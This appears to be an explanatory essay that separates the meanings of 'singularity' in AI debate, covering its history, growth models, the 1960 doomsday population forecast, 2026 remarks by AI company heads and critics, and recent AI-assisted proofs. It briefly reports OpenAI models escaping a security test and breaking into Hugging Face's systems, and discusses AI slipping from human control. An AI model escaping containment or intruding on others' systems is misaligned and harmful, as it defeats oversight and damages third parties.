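# What "singularity" means in the AI debate: the separate claims and the evidence each one needs

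## The history of the word and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence, becomes so fast or so strange that human life cannot carry on as before. Writers took the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. For decades the idea belonged mostly to mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists. In 2026 several heads of AI companies applied the word to the present day without making clear which of several older ideas they meant.

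### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. It comes from a memorial of John von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, written for other mathematicians by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam gives the matter one sentence, in which he reports an impression about the pace of change and doesn't mention thinking machines, a date or a mechanism.

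The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an article that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

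Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, which includes designing machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if people build a machine that can out-design them, it can design something better than itself, because it is itself a human design, and that the same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems, which Chalmers granted for the sake of argument. It also leaves open how much better each generation is and how long it takes to build, and an "explosion" needs the improvements to be large enough and the building times short enough.

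Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, linked the word to intelligent machines in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Human forecasters can model a world that humans run, but not one driven by something smarter. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who, he thought, had meant ordinary progress. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He thought that intellect could come from computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers,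 or biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). The window has about four years left. More usefully, the 1993 paper described what failure would look like, which few later forecasters have done. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines that never woke up.

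In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, with people merging with their machines instead of falling behind them. He repeated both dates in 2024. He bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) sets out step by step. In this account, each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress is exponential. Success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and then a new method takes over. The forecast depends on that last step, but a trend in one method doesn't guarantee that a successor will arrive on time. Chalmers thought the obstacle to AI was finding the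 right algorithms, so he considered hardware charts a poor guide to when it would arrive.

Economists use the word in a sense closer to the mathematical one, for growth that goes to infinity. They found that such growth was possible in models where the economy produces its own technological progress, and mostly tried to exclude it. Sandberg quotes two growth theorists who consider a model plausible only if it rules out reaching infinite knowledge in finite time, and who choose their equations accordingly. William Nordhaus, by contrast, later looked for signs of such growth in economic statistics.

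### Sorting the meanings

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that different ideas of the singularity were being mixed into "Singularity paste". He divided the discussion into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's school, holds at its core that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. In its strong form the curves are smooth enough to date particular inventions in advance.
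- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school, holds that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind. In its strong form that future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, holds that minds able to improve minds close a feedback loop. In its strong form each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

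Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is making predictions about a world that is unpredictable under the strong event-horizon claim. The extrapolation also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress would leave the old curve as soon as faster minds took over the design work. A smooth trend line is therefore poor evidence for a runaway, though people often cite it as such.

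Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew finer distinctions and listed nine meanings in his survey. Besides the ideas in Yudkowsky's schools, they include technology that speeds up its own development, the mere arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of social organisation, and a crisis brought on by too much complexity. Another meaning, close to the reverse of the popular idea, is the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already dismissed this one as a definition with no argument attached. The last is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg notes few if any people find plausible.

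Sandberg then asked what mathematical model, if any, lay behind each meaning, which revealed details that the verbal definitions hide. For example, a dramatic event need not involve any acceleration. If machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low level, and human ability occupies a narrow band higher up, observers will notice little for years. Machines will then pass through the human range quickly and keep improving. Sandberg also objected that sceptics often dismiss all singularity claims as unphysical because they assume that every one involves a literal infinity.

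Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity": a loose one, meaning rapid change with unpredictable results; a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity; and one in between, which he considered the core sense, meaning Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it reaches infinity. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat the singularity as an end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, meaning AI that improves its own capacity to improve. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, researchers who work on keeping AI under control have largely stopped using the word.

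### Levels, growth rates and infinity

Discussions of speed easily confuse a quantity's level, its growth rate and the change in its growth rate. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and reaches 150, 210 and 273 over the next three years. It gains 50, then 60, then 63, so its line on a chart gets steeper every year. But its growth rate, the gain as a percentage of the previous year's level, falls from 50 percent to 40 and then 30. A steepening line therefore does not show that the growth rate is rising or even holding steady.

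Exponential growth has a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time. If the growth rate rises, each doubling takes less time than the last. The quantity need not reach infinity in a finite time, though people tend to assume it must. The table shows how many years three quantities, each starting at 1, take to reach a given size.

| Size reached | Every doubling takes 1 year | Doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … year | Doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … year |
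|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.875 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| Infinity | never | never | 2 |

The right-hand column is the one with a mathematical singularity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 2 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. After ten doublings, about 17 hours remain for all the rest. Growth in the middle column also keeps speeding up, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, so the quantity becomes enormous but never infinite. Kurzweil's law, the basis of the most famous singularity forecast, has roughly the shape of the middle column. Its growth rate rises exponentially, but the quantity is still finite on every date, so the curve has no mathematical singularity.

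Early data are not enough to tell these curves apart. Someone who measured only at the start and after one year would find that all three quantities had reached 2. Measurements up to size 4 would rule out the exponential but could not distinguish the other two curves, only one of which reaches infinity in a finite time.

What makes the right-hand quantity singular is that its growth rate climbs in proportion to its level. Its size after t years is 2/(2 − t), and each time the size doubles, the growth rate doubles as well. Sandberg gives the general rule, from the growth theorists he quotes. Let X be the stock of knowledge and let it increase at the rate

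dX/dt = g·X^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ says how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but by a shrinking percentage. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The right-hand column has φ = 2, but 1.1 would do, only later. Exponential growth is a knife-edge in this equation, and Sandberg took that as a reason to doubt economists who assume it as the normal case.

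Chalmers traces the AI version of the argument to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and an early essay by Yudkowsky. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips. If human-level AIs running on those chips take over the design, they run twice as fast after two years. The next doubling then takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed would become infinite after four years. The argument requires every doubling to take two years of work as the designers experience time. If each doubling is harder than the last, the doubling times may not add up to a finite total, and much of the present dispute about self-improvement is about whether doublings do get harder. Physical limits would in any case keep the speed finite. Chalmers replied that human thought is probably nowhere near those limits, so a process that reached them could still go far beyond it.

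When a model's curve reaches infinity on a certain date, that date is best read as the point by which the model must stop applying. Sandberg argues that the curve may describe events well until close to that date, when some factor it leaves out takes over. Whether something spectacular happens first is a separate question. One such curve is more than sixty years old, so it can be checked against what has happened since.

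### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, forecast the growth of the human population. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population might cope with nature better than a small one, and its growth rate might rise with its size. They fitted a formula based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958.

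World population came out at about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The exact formula raises the years left to the power 0.99, which makes little difference. The fit was close, with a typical error of around 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. As in the right-hand column of the table, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, which does not follow from its own equation. The calculated end point was 2026.87, or mid-November, with a margin of five and a half years either way, so the precise day was a joke. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020).

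Von Foerster and colleagues stressed how steady their forecast was. They said that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they themselves had to extend the record by only 4 percent. That figure greatly understates the extrapolation, because the data covered almost none of the curve when measured in doublings. Under their formula, population had doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. The formula also fails when run backwards, as they admitted, because it implies that the first human being lived 200 billion years ago.

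Accounts differ on when population left the curve. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, puts the break in the 1960s, when population growth slowed. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) has the equation on track through 1973. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still above the curve in 1994. Most of the disagreement disappears when growth rate and population level are considered separately. The world's growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising, to 2.7 percent by 1990 and 3.7 percent by 2000. But population had entered the 1960s somewhat above the curve, at about 3 billion against a calculated 2.8 billion, and the curve took decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the level in 1994 would therefore have judged the forecast sound, roughly thirty years after the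 growth rate had started to fall. By 2000 the formula gave 6.9 billion people, and the world had about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2026 it gives some 200 billion, against a true figure of a little over 8 billion.

The curve depended on a loop in which more people produced more inventions and more inventions supported more people. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993, and Sandberg reproduces the model. In it, income per head stays at subsistence because every gain in output goes into feeding a larger population, and technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, so population reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve broke because people in much of the world grew richer and had fewer children in the second half of the twentieth century, not because of famine or lack of room. Technology kept improving, but the gains no longer led to proportionally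 more people. Sandberg reports an attempt by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen to rescue the general model. Heylighen reads the change as a switch from many short lives to fewer, longer ones with more invested in each child, so that technology now matters more to the loop than population size does. He may be right, but this explanation came after the curve had failed.

Von Foerster and colleagues had hoped that growth would slow. Their headline made the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia, and they ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the average family to just above two children. The date they forecast was worthless, but their argument that the pattern of two thousand years could not last much longer proved right within a decade.

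Alexander calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled and asks whether AI could bring it back. Wealth had supported more people, and hence more researchers, whose inventions created more wealth. That loop broke because greater wealth stopped leading to more people. If money can buy machines that do research, the pace of invention no longer has to depend on population growth.

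## Working out which claim a statement makes

Alexander's loop, in which money buys machines that do research and the research makes more money, has several steps. Machines could become good at research without speeding it up, or speed it up without making anyone much richer. Someone who says the singularity has begun may be thinking of any of these steps, so the first task is to find out which. Most such statements make one or more of five claims.

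- **Capability:** AI systems can do more under test than earlier ones could, and the gains are coming faster.
- **Adoption:** people and firms are taking up AI unusually fast and using it for more of what they do.
- **Research:** AI speeds up research, either because researchers get more done with it or, more strongly, because AI itself advances faster than it would without AI's help.
- **Self-improvement:** AI improves AI, either by building its own successor or, more strongly, in a loop that keeps speeding up progress with no growth in computing power or human researchers.
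- **Economy:** AI is pushing output and productivity far off their earlier trend.

The research and self-improvement claims each have a weaker and a stronger version, and people often cite evidence for the weaker one as if it proved the stronger. Uplift, the extra work that people get done with AI, doesn't translate directly into research acceleration, the extra speed at which AI advances, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a model to train. Similarly, an AI system could build its successor with no human help, but the successor might be only slightly better, and the next improvement smaller still. The table lists these versions separately, so it has seven rows.

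| Claim | Quantity to measure | Baseline | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is getting more capable, faster | Results of successive models on the same tests | The rate of improvement in earlier years | Results stop improving, or improve no faster than before |
| AI is spreading fast | How many people or firms use AI, how much and for what | The same survey in earlier years; earlier technologies at the same age | Use levels off, or grows no faster than use of earlier technologies did |
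| Researchers work faster | Work of equal quality finished in a given time | The same kind of work without AI | People with AI finish no more, once they have checked and repaired its output |
| AI progress is faster | How much capability advances in a year | The estimated advance without AI's help | More computing power and more staff explain the whole speed-up |
| AI builds its successor | The share of the work on a new model that AI does, including the choice of what to try | The share for earlier models | People still make the decisions on which the new model's quality depends |
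| The loop sustains itself | The pace of progress while computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed | The pace in the previous round | Progress slows under those conditions |
| AI is transforming the economy | Output, employment, and output per unit of labour and capital combined (total factor productivity) | The trend before AI | Growth stays within its historical range |

### Questions to put to any statement

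A reader can judge how much of a statement is testable by asking what has changed, compared with when, by how much, who can check it, and what would show it to be false.

Some writers answer the first question themselves. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) defines the singularity as economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail, a strong form of the economic claim. The philosopher Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as a break in human history that follows an intelligence explosion, so a test of his version would start with the self-sustaining loop. Most speakers are less explicit, so the date and size of the change they predict matter a good deal. An increase in capability is not enough by itself, since AI was more capable in 2020 than in 2019 and hardly anyone took that for the singularity.

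These claims are harder to check than claims in most subjects. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told TechCentral that AI companies will at first hold much of the evidence, so outsiders partly depend on what the companies disclose. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company adds to its codebase. TechCentral points out that the public knows this only because Anthropic chose to publish the figure, in a post arguing for the safety rules the company prefers.

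A claim from November 2026 shows what usable answers look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed AI research at Anthropic. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that the rate of progress there has roughly doubled since October 2025, and that METR attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is a claim about research acceleration with a start date, a size and an outside assessor. Someone could refute it by showing that extra computing power accounts for the doubling. invertedpassion also warns that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the important figures, and that a company about to sell shares to the public has an interest in appearing to accelerate.

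### What the company heads said

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026) that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated this ending beforehand. In June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in those foothills. He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. The word "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, so Hassabis was making a forecast, mainly about capability and the economy.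 He said how large the change could be and when people could judge the forecast, but nothing that happened in 2026 could show it false.

Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, had been calling the present the singularity since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. He was responding to a post about recent AI advances, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Some reports present his post as agreement with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose remark actually came three days later. Musk soon repeated the line and gave a reason, that AI "is already superhuman at many things". That is a capability claim, but it has no baseline to distinguish today's AI from older machines such as pocket calculators, which have been superhuman at arithmetic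 for half a century.

On an episode of the podcast *Relentless* published on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss such a moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". He expected the result to be hugely positive. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

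In the remarks the press quoted, Altman did not say what had changed. Journalists supplied four different definitions of the singularity, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. ABC News defined it as the point where AI can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez defined it as AI that surpasses humans. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined it as the point where people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance.

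Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is often grouped with these leaders, but he made a different claim. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists him among those who used the word in 2026, but it reports him saying on a 23 March podcast that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". The two remarks are compatible, because AGI is a level of capability, and a person can think machines have reached it without thinking they have begun to improve themselves. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Taken literally, that phrase is more modest, since an exponential never reaches infinity.

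### *The Gentle Singularity*

Altman had been more careful in writing, though *The Gentle Singularity*, which he posted on his blog on 10 June 2025, opens as boldly as he later spoke: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn explains in *Past the event horizon?* (2025) that "takeoff" is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Later in his essay, Altman reports hearing from scientists that AI has made them two or three times more productive. He argues that progress would speed up further if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and grants that it differs from a system that updates its own code with no human involved.

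The productivity figure is a claim about uplift. It gives the size of the gain relative to the same scientists before they had AI, and a controlled comparison could refute it. Altman's only evidence for it is what scientists say about themselves. The sentence about a decade's work is conditional, so it makes no claim about the present. Altman also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", which is a dated forecast about capability.

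In the essay, "recursive self-improvement" covers people using AI to build better AI. Axios reserves the full form of the term for AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. It judges that the industry has not reached that point, because people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Shivam considers self-improvement a checkable threshold, since a system either does it or doesn't. But AI can do any share of the work, from none to all, so the question has a yes-or-no answer only after someone has said how much human work the term allows.

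The gentle version is also harder to test than the older one. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, whereas in Altman's account the change begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal. Anyone who holds Altman's view can count each new ability as a further sign and explain away the absence of visible upheaval. The claim needs a number to be testable, and the productivity figure is the best one Altman offers.

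### What the sceptics deny

The researchers who answered Musk and Altman mostly did not challenge the claims about capability and adoption. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied, "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral. According to Shivam, his reason was that Altman had said in June that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If AI does not yet do a large part of the research, it is not building its successor, so Russell's reply counts strongly against the self-improvement claim. Altman may still have been sincere, since he may have meant the larval kind of self-improvement, which requires much less.

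Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is saying that the capability claim, even if true, is not enough to justify using the word, without denying any of the five claims.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks an important part is missing. Current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. He told Business Insider, in remarks that The Week reports, that using them is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". So he accepts the weak version of self-improvement but denies that the strong one has arrived.

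Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, raise a similar objection, that AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter (University of Sydney, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, 2026). Their second objection, quoted in The Week, is more unusual. They say there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, it makes little sense to say that AI is catching up with humans or has overtaken them. That would also weaken Good's argument, which assumes such a ladder. We could still say that AI has improved on a particular test, but anyone who calls it "more capable" would always need to specify at what.

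Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that none of the company heads had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several meanings and rejects the claim under each. He disputes the economic claim by pointing to firms that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired again, and by noting that the age of abundance promised by Musk and others has not arrived. He disputes the claim that AI has surpassed people by using ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. By his count, AI could do two at most. That count may need revising, because Marcus wrote before AI companies announced their mathematical results in the autumn. The rehiring is fair evidence about employment but has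 little bearing on the laboratories, where AI could be speeding up research even if other companies still need their staff. Marcus thought Hassabis's word "foothills" was safer.

Two people can also agree on the claim and still disagree about the facts. TechCentral put the question to Rosman and to Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital. Both say the test is whether AI drives the development of better AI. Sidley says this has begun, because Claude will design and write the next version of Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges". Rosman would not confidently say so. TechCentral leans towards caution, because writing most of a product's code falls well short of designing a new model, which also involves its architecture, training data and evaluation. Since Sidley and Rosman agree on the test, evidence could settle their disagreement.

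### Unpredictability, control and merger

Some people who talk about the singularity mean none of the five claims. Their statements still mean something, but they need different evidence, and the findings in the table above can't prove or refute them.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean unpredictability, which depends on who is predicting. One could test for it by collecting dated forecasts about AI and checking whether their errors grow from year to year. A single surprising event is weak evidence, and Vinge also required that minds smarter than ours be the cause.

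When James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman, he meant that humans had lost control. He told Business Insider that the July breach showed AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, replied in the interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape is not enough. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which he said "didn't happen at all". Marcus adds that people can still switch the systems off. Control is a separate matter from speed, because people can lose control of a computer worm that never improves, and a laboratory could in principle keep control of a model that improves very fast. A statement about control is about safety, and the evidence for it comes from how systems behave and whether anyone can stop them.

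Kurzweil's end point is the merger of humans with machines. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a November package called "Welcome to the Singularity", discusses this idea alongside whether AI can be good or conscious. Kurzweil tells Fortune that putting language inside a machine has "already been done" and is a way for people to expand who they are. That definition is so loose that printed books might also count as merger. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that anyone should want a literal merger, because after too many changes to the brain "the person who remains may not even be you". AI test scores would not help settle their disagreement, which requires evidence about brain implants and a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

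### The case for keeping one word

People who use a single word can reasonably argue that the changes may arrive together because each causes the next. The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes a widespread belief among AI researchers and entrepreneurs that AI will get better at improving itself, its capabilities will take off, and the singularity will follow. Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, similarly reads Altman's essay as a forecast about several feedback loops running at once, in which AI speeds up research, the research yields better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Someone who measured each part separately might find only modest changes and miss their combined effect. Historians usefully apply the single term "Industrial Revolution" to changes in power,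 textiles and transport that fed one another.

But a causal argument fails if any one step fails, as happened with von Foerster's population forecast. The steps may also happen at very different speeds. Axios notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and staff have to learn when to trust the systems. If the changes do arrive together, measuring each one separately will show it.

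Bostrom offers a second defence by comparing the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off for good without noticing. Rosman likewise doubts that people will recognise a clear threshold when it comes. If they are right, a sceptic cannot prove that nothing has happened by pointing out that life seems ordinary. But Altman cannot use the feeling of being "in the moment" as evidence either. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also expects people to identify the singularity only in hindsight, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so every generation on it will think that it lives at the turning point. Bostrom's comparison still leaves room for measurement, because a physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, whatever the traveller feels. Nobody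 has a comparable formula for AI, but one would be useful because the change is hard to see from inside.

### A worked example

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, made one of the fuller arguments that the singularity has started. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), published on 28 November, draws on six days of AI news and on results from the preceding months. He warns that nobody has independently checked several of them. His items, sorted by claim, are as follows.

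| Item | Claim it could support | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude | Capability | Independent checking, and an account of who did which part |
| Rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture, from Anthropic and OpenAI, five hours apart | Capability | Independent checking |
| Three months between a partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis and the claimed proof | Capability, and in particular faster gains | More than two points, and a way to measure the distance between them |
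| Six papers that Google posted in one day and says its agents wrote from a prompt alone | Capability | Outside review, which none of the six had yet had |
| OpenAI's proof that the cost exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, down from a record of about 2.37, which outside mathematicians have since written up and extended | Capability; possibly faster AI progress | Evidence that AI developers use the result and gain speed from it |
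| A quantum gravity proposal that a Stanford physicist developed over months with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model | Researchers work faster | An estimate of the time without AI, and a judgement on the physics |
| The likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook of 1808, which a historian found with the same model in 22 minutes | Researchers work faster | The time the search would take without AI, and confirmation of the name |
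| The factoring of a 270-digit number, for which Claude adapted decades-old software | Researchers work faster | A comparison with engineers working alone |
| Rumours that a laboratory has found a fast way to factor large numbers | None yet | A result |
| An essay by Meta's chief AI officer warning that superintelligence is arriving | None | It is an opinion about the future, so it has to wait |

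The three-month gap between the partial result and the full proof, which Bauschard calls "the real headline", is weaker evidence than it looks. We have no scale for measuring how close the partial result was to a full proof, and nobody knows how long the next problem of similar difficulty will take.

He says his argument doesn't need every item to hold, because it rests on a pattern in which AI now produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge goes into building better AI. The first half is a capability claim, and he is right that it can hold even if a few of the proofs fail. The matrix result alone, which independent mathematicians have taken up, is some evidence for it. The second half is a claim about research acceleration or self-improvement, and supporting it requires tracing a discovery into the making of a model and measuring its effect there.

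The matrix result comes closest, since AI models spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices. But the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become enormous, and the methods behind earlier records are slower than ordinary ones at any size that real computers handle. The theorem could therefore be a major advance in mathematics without making AI models any cheaper to train.

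Bauschard writes, "That loop is what the word Singularity was always about." This is true in the tradition of Good, but Ulam's original sentence contains no loop, and neither does the economists' definition. A reader could therefore accept all the mathematics on the list and still reject the essay's title. Rejecting the mathematics wouldn't rule out the title either, because a company might have a loop running without ever having proved a theorem.

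## Testing the claim that AI is getting more capable, faster

Most of the items on Bauschard's list are single achievements, which he takes as signs of speed. A single result can show that a model did something remarkable, if someone independent has checked it and we know what people contributed. To show that models are improving, we need results from an older and a newer model on the same test. To show that the improvement is speeding up, we need rates of improvement from two different periods, measured on the same scale, and the later rate must be higher by more than chance could plausibly explain.

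### The mathematical results of 2026

A computer can check every step of a proof, which makes mathematics a good field for judging single achievements. But a correct proof can be a smaller achievement than its announcement suggests. In November 2025, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that had gone unnoticed. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved another Erdős problem, open for more than thirty years, and this time proof-checking software confirmed the argument. But the problem had two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and that without that condition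 the problem follows from a known result.

The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain away. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. It warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

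One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. The positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and called the new one "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

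Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that each step follows from the last, but people still have to check that the code states the right problem and adds no hidden assumptions. That check took a day, and on 21 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two bodies that support Lean and its main library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own wording of the hypothesis, and separate programs rechecked the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

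So the proof is almost certainly right, although James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, notes that no human yet fully understands it. A Clay prize requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, so the lack of one is little reason to doubt the proof for now.

It is harder to establish how much of the work Claude did, because the evidence is Alpöge's own account. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he published the day after its shares began trading. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports his account of months of work with the model. He says he chose the general direction, while Claude made specific technical suggestions and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics. Brian Conrad, a mathematician quoted in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician*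 (2026), criticised him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. If anything, that criticism supports the view that the model did much of the work.

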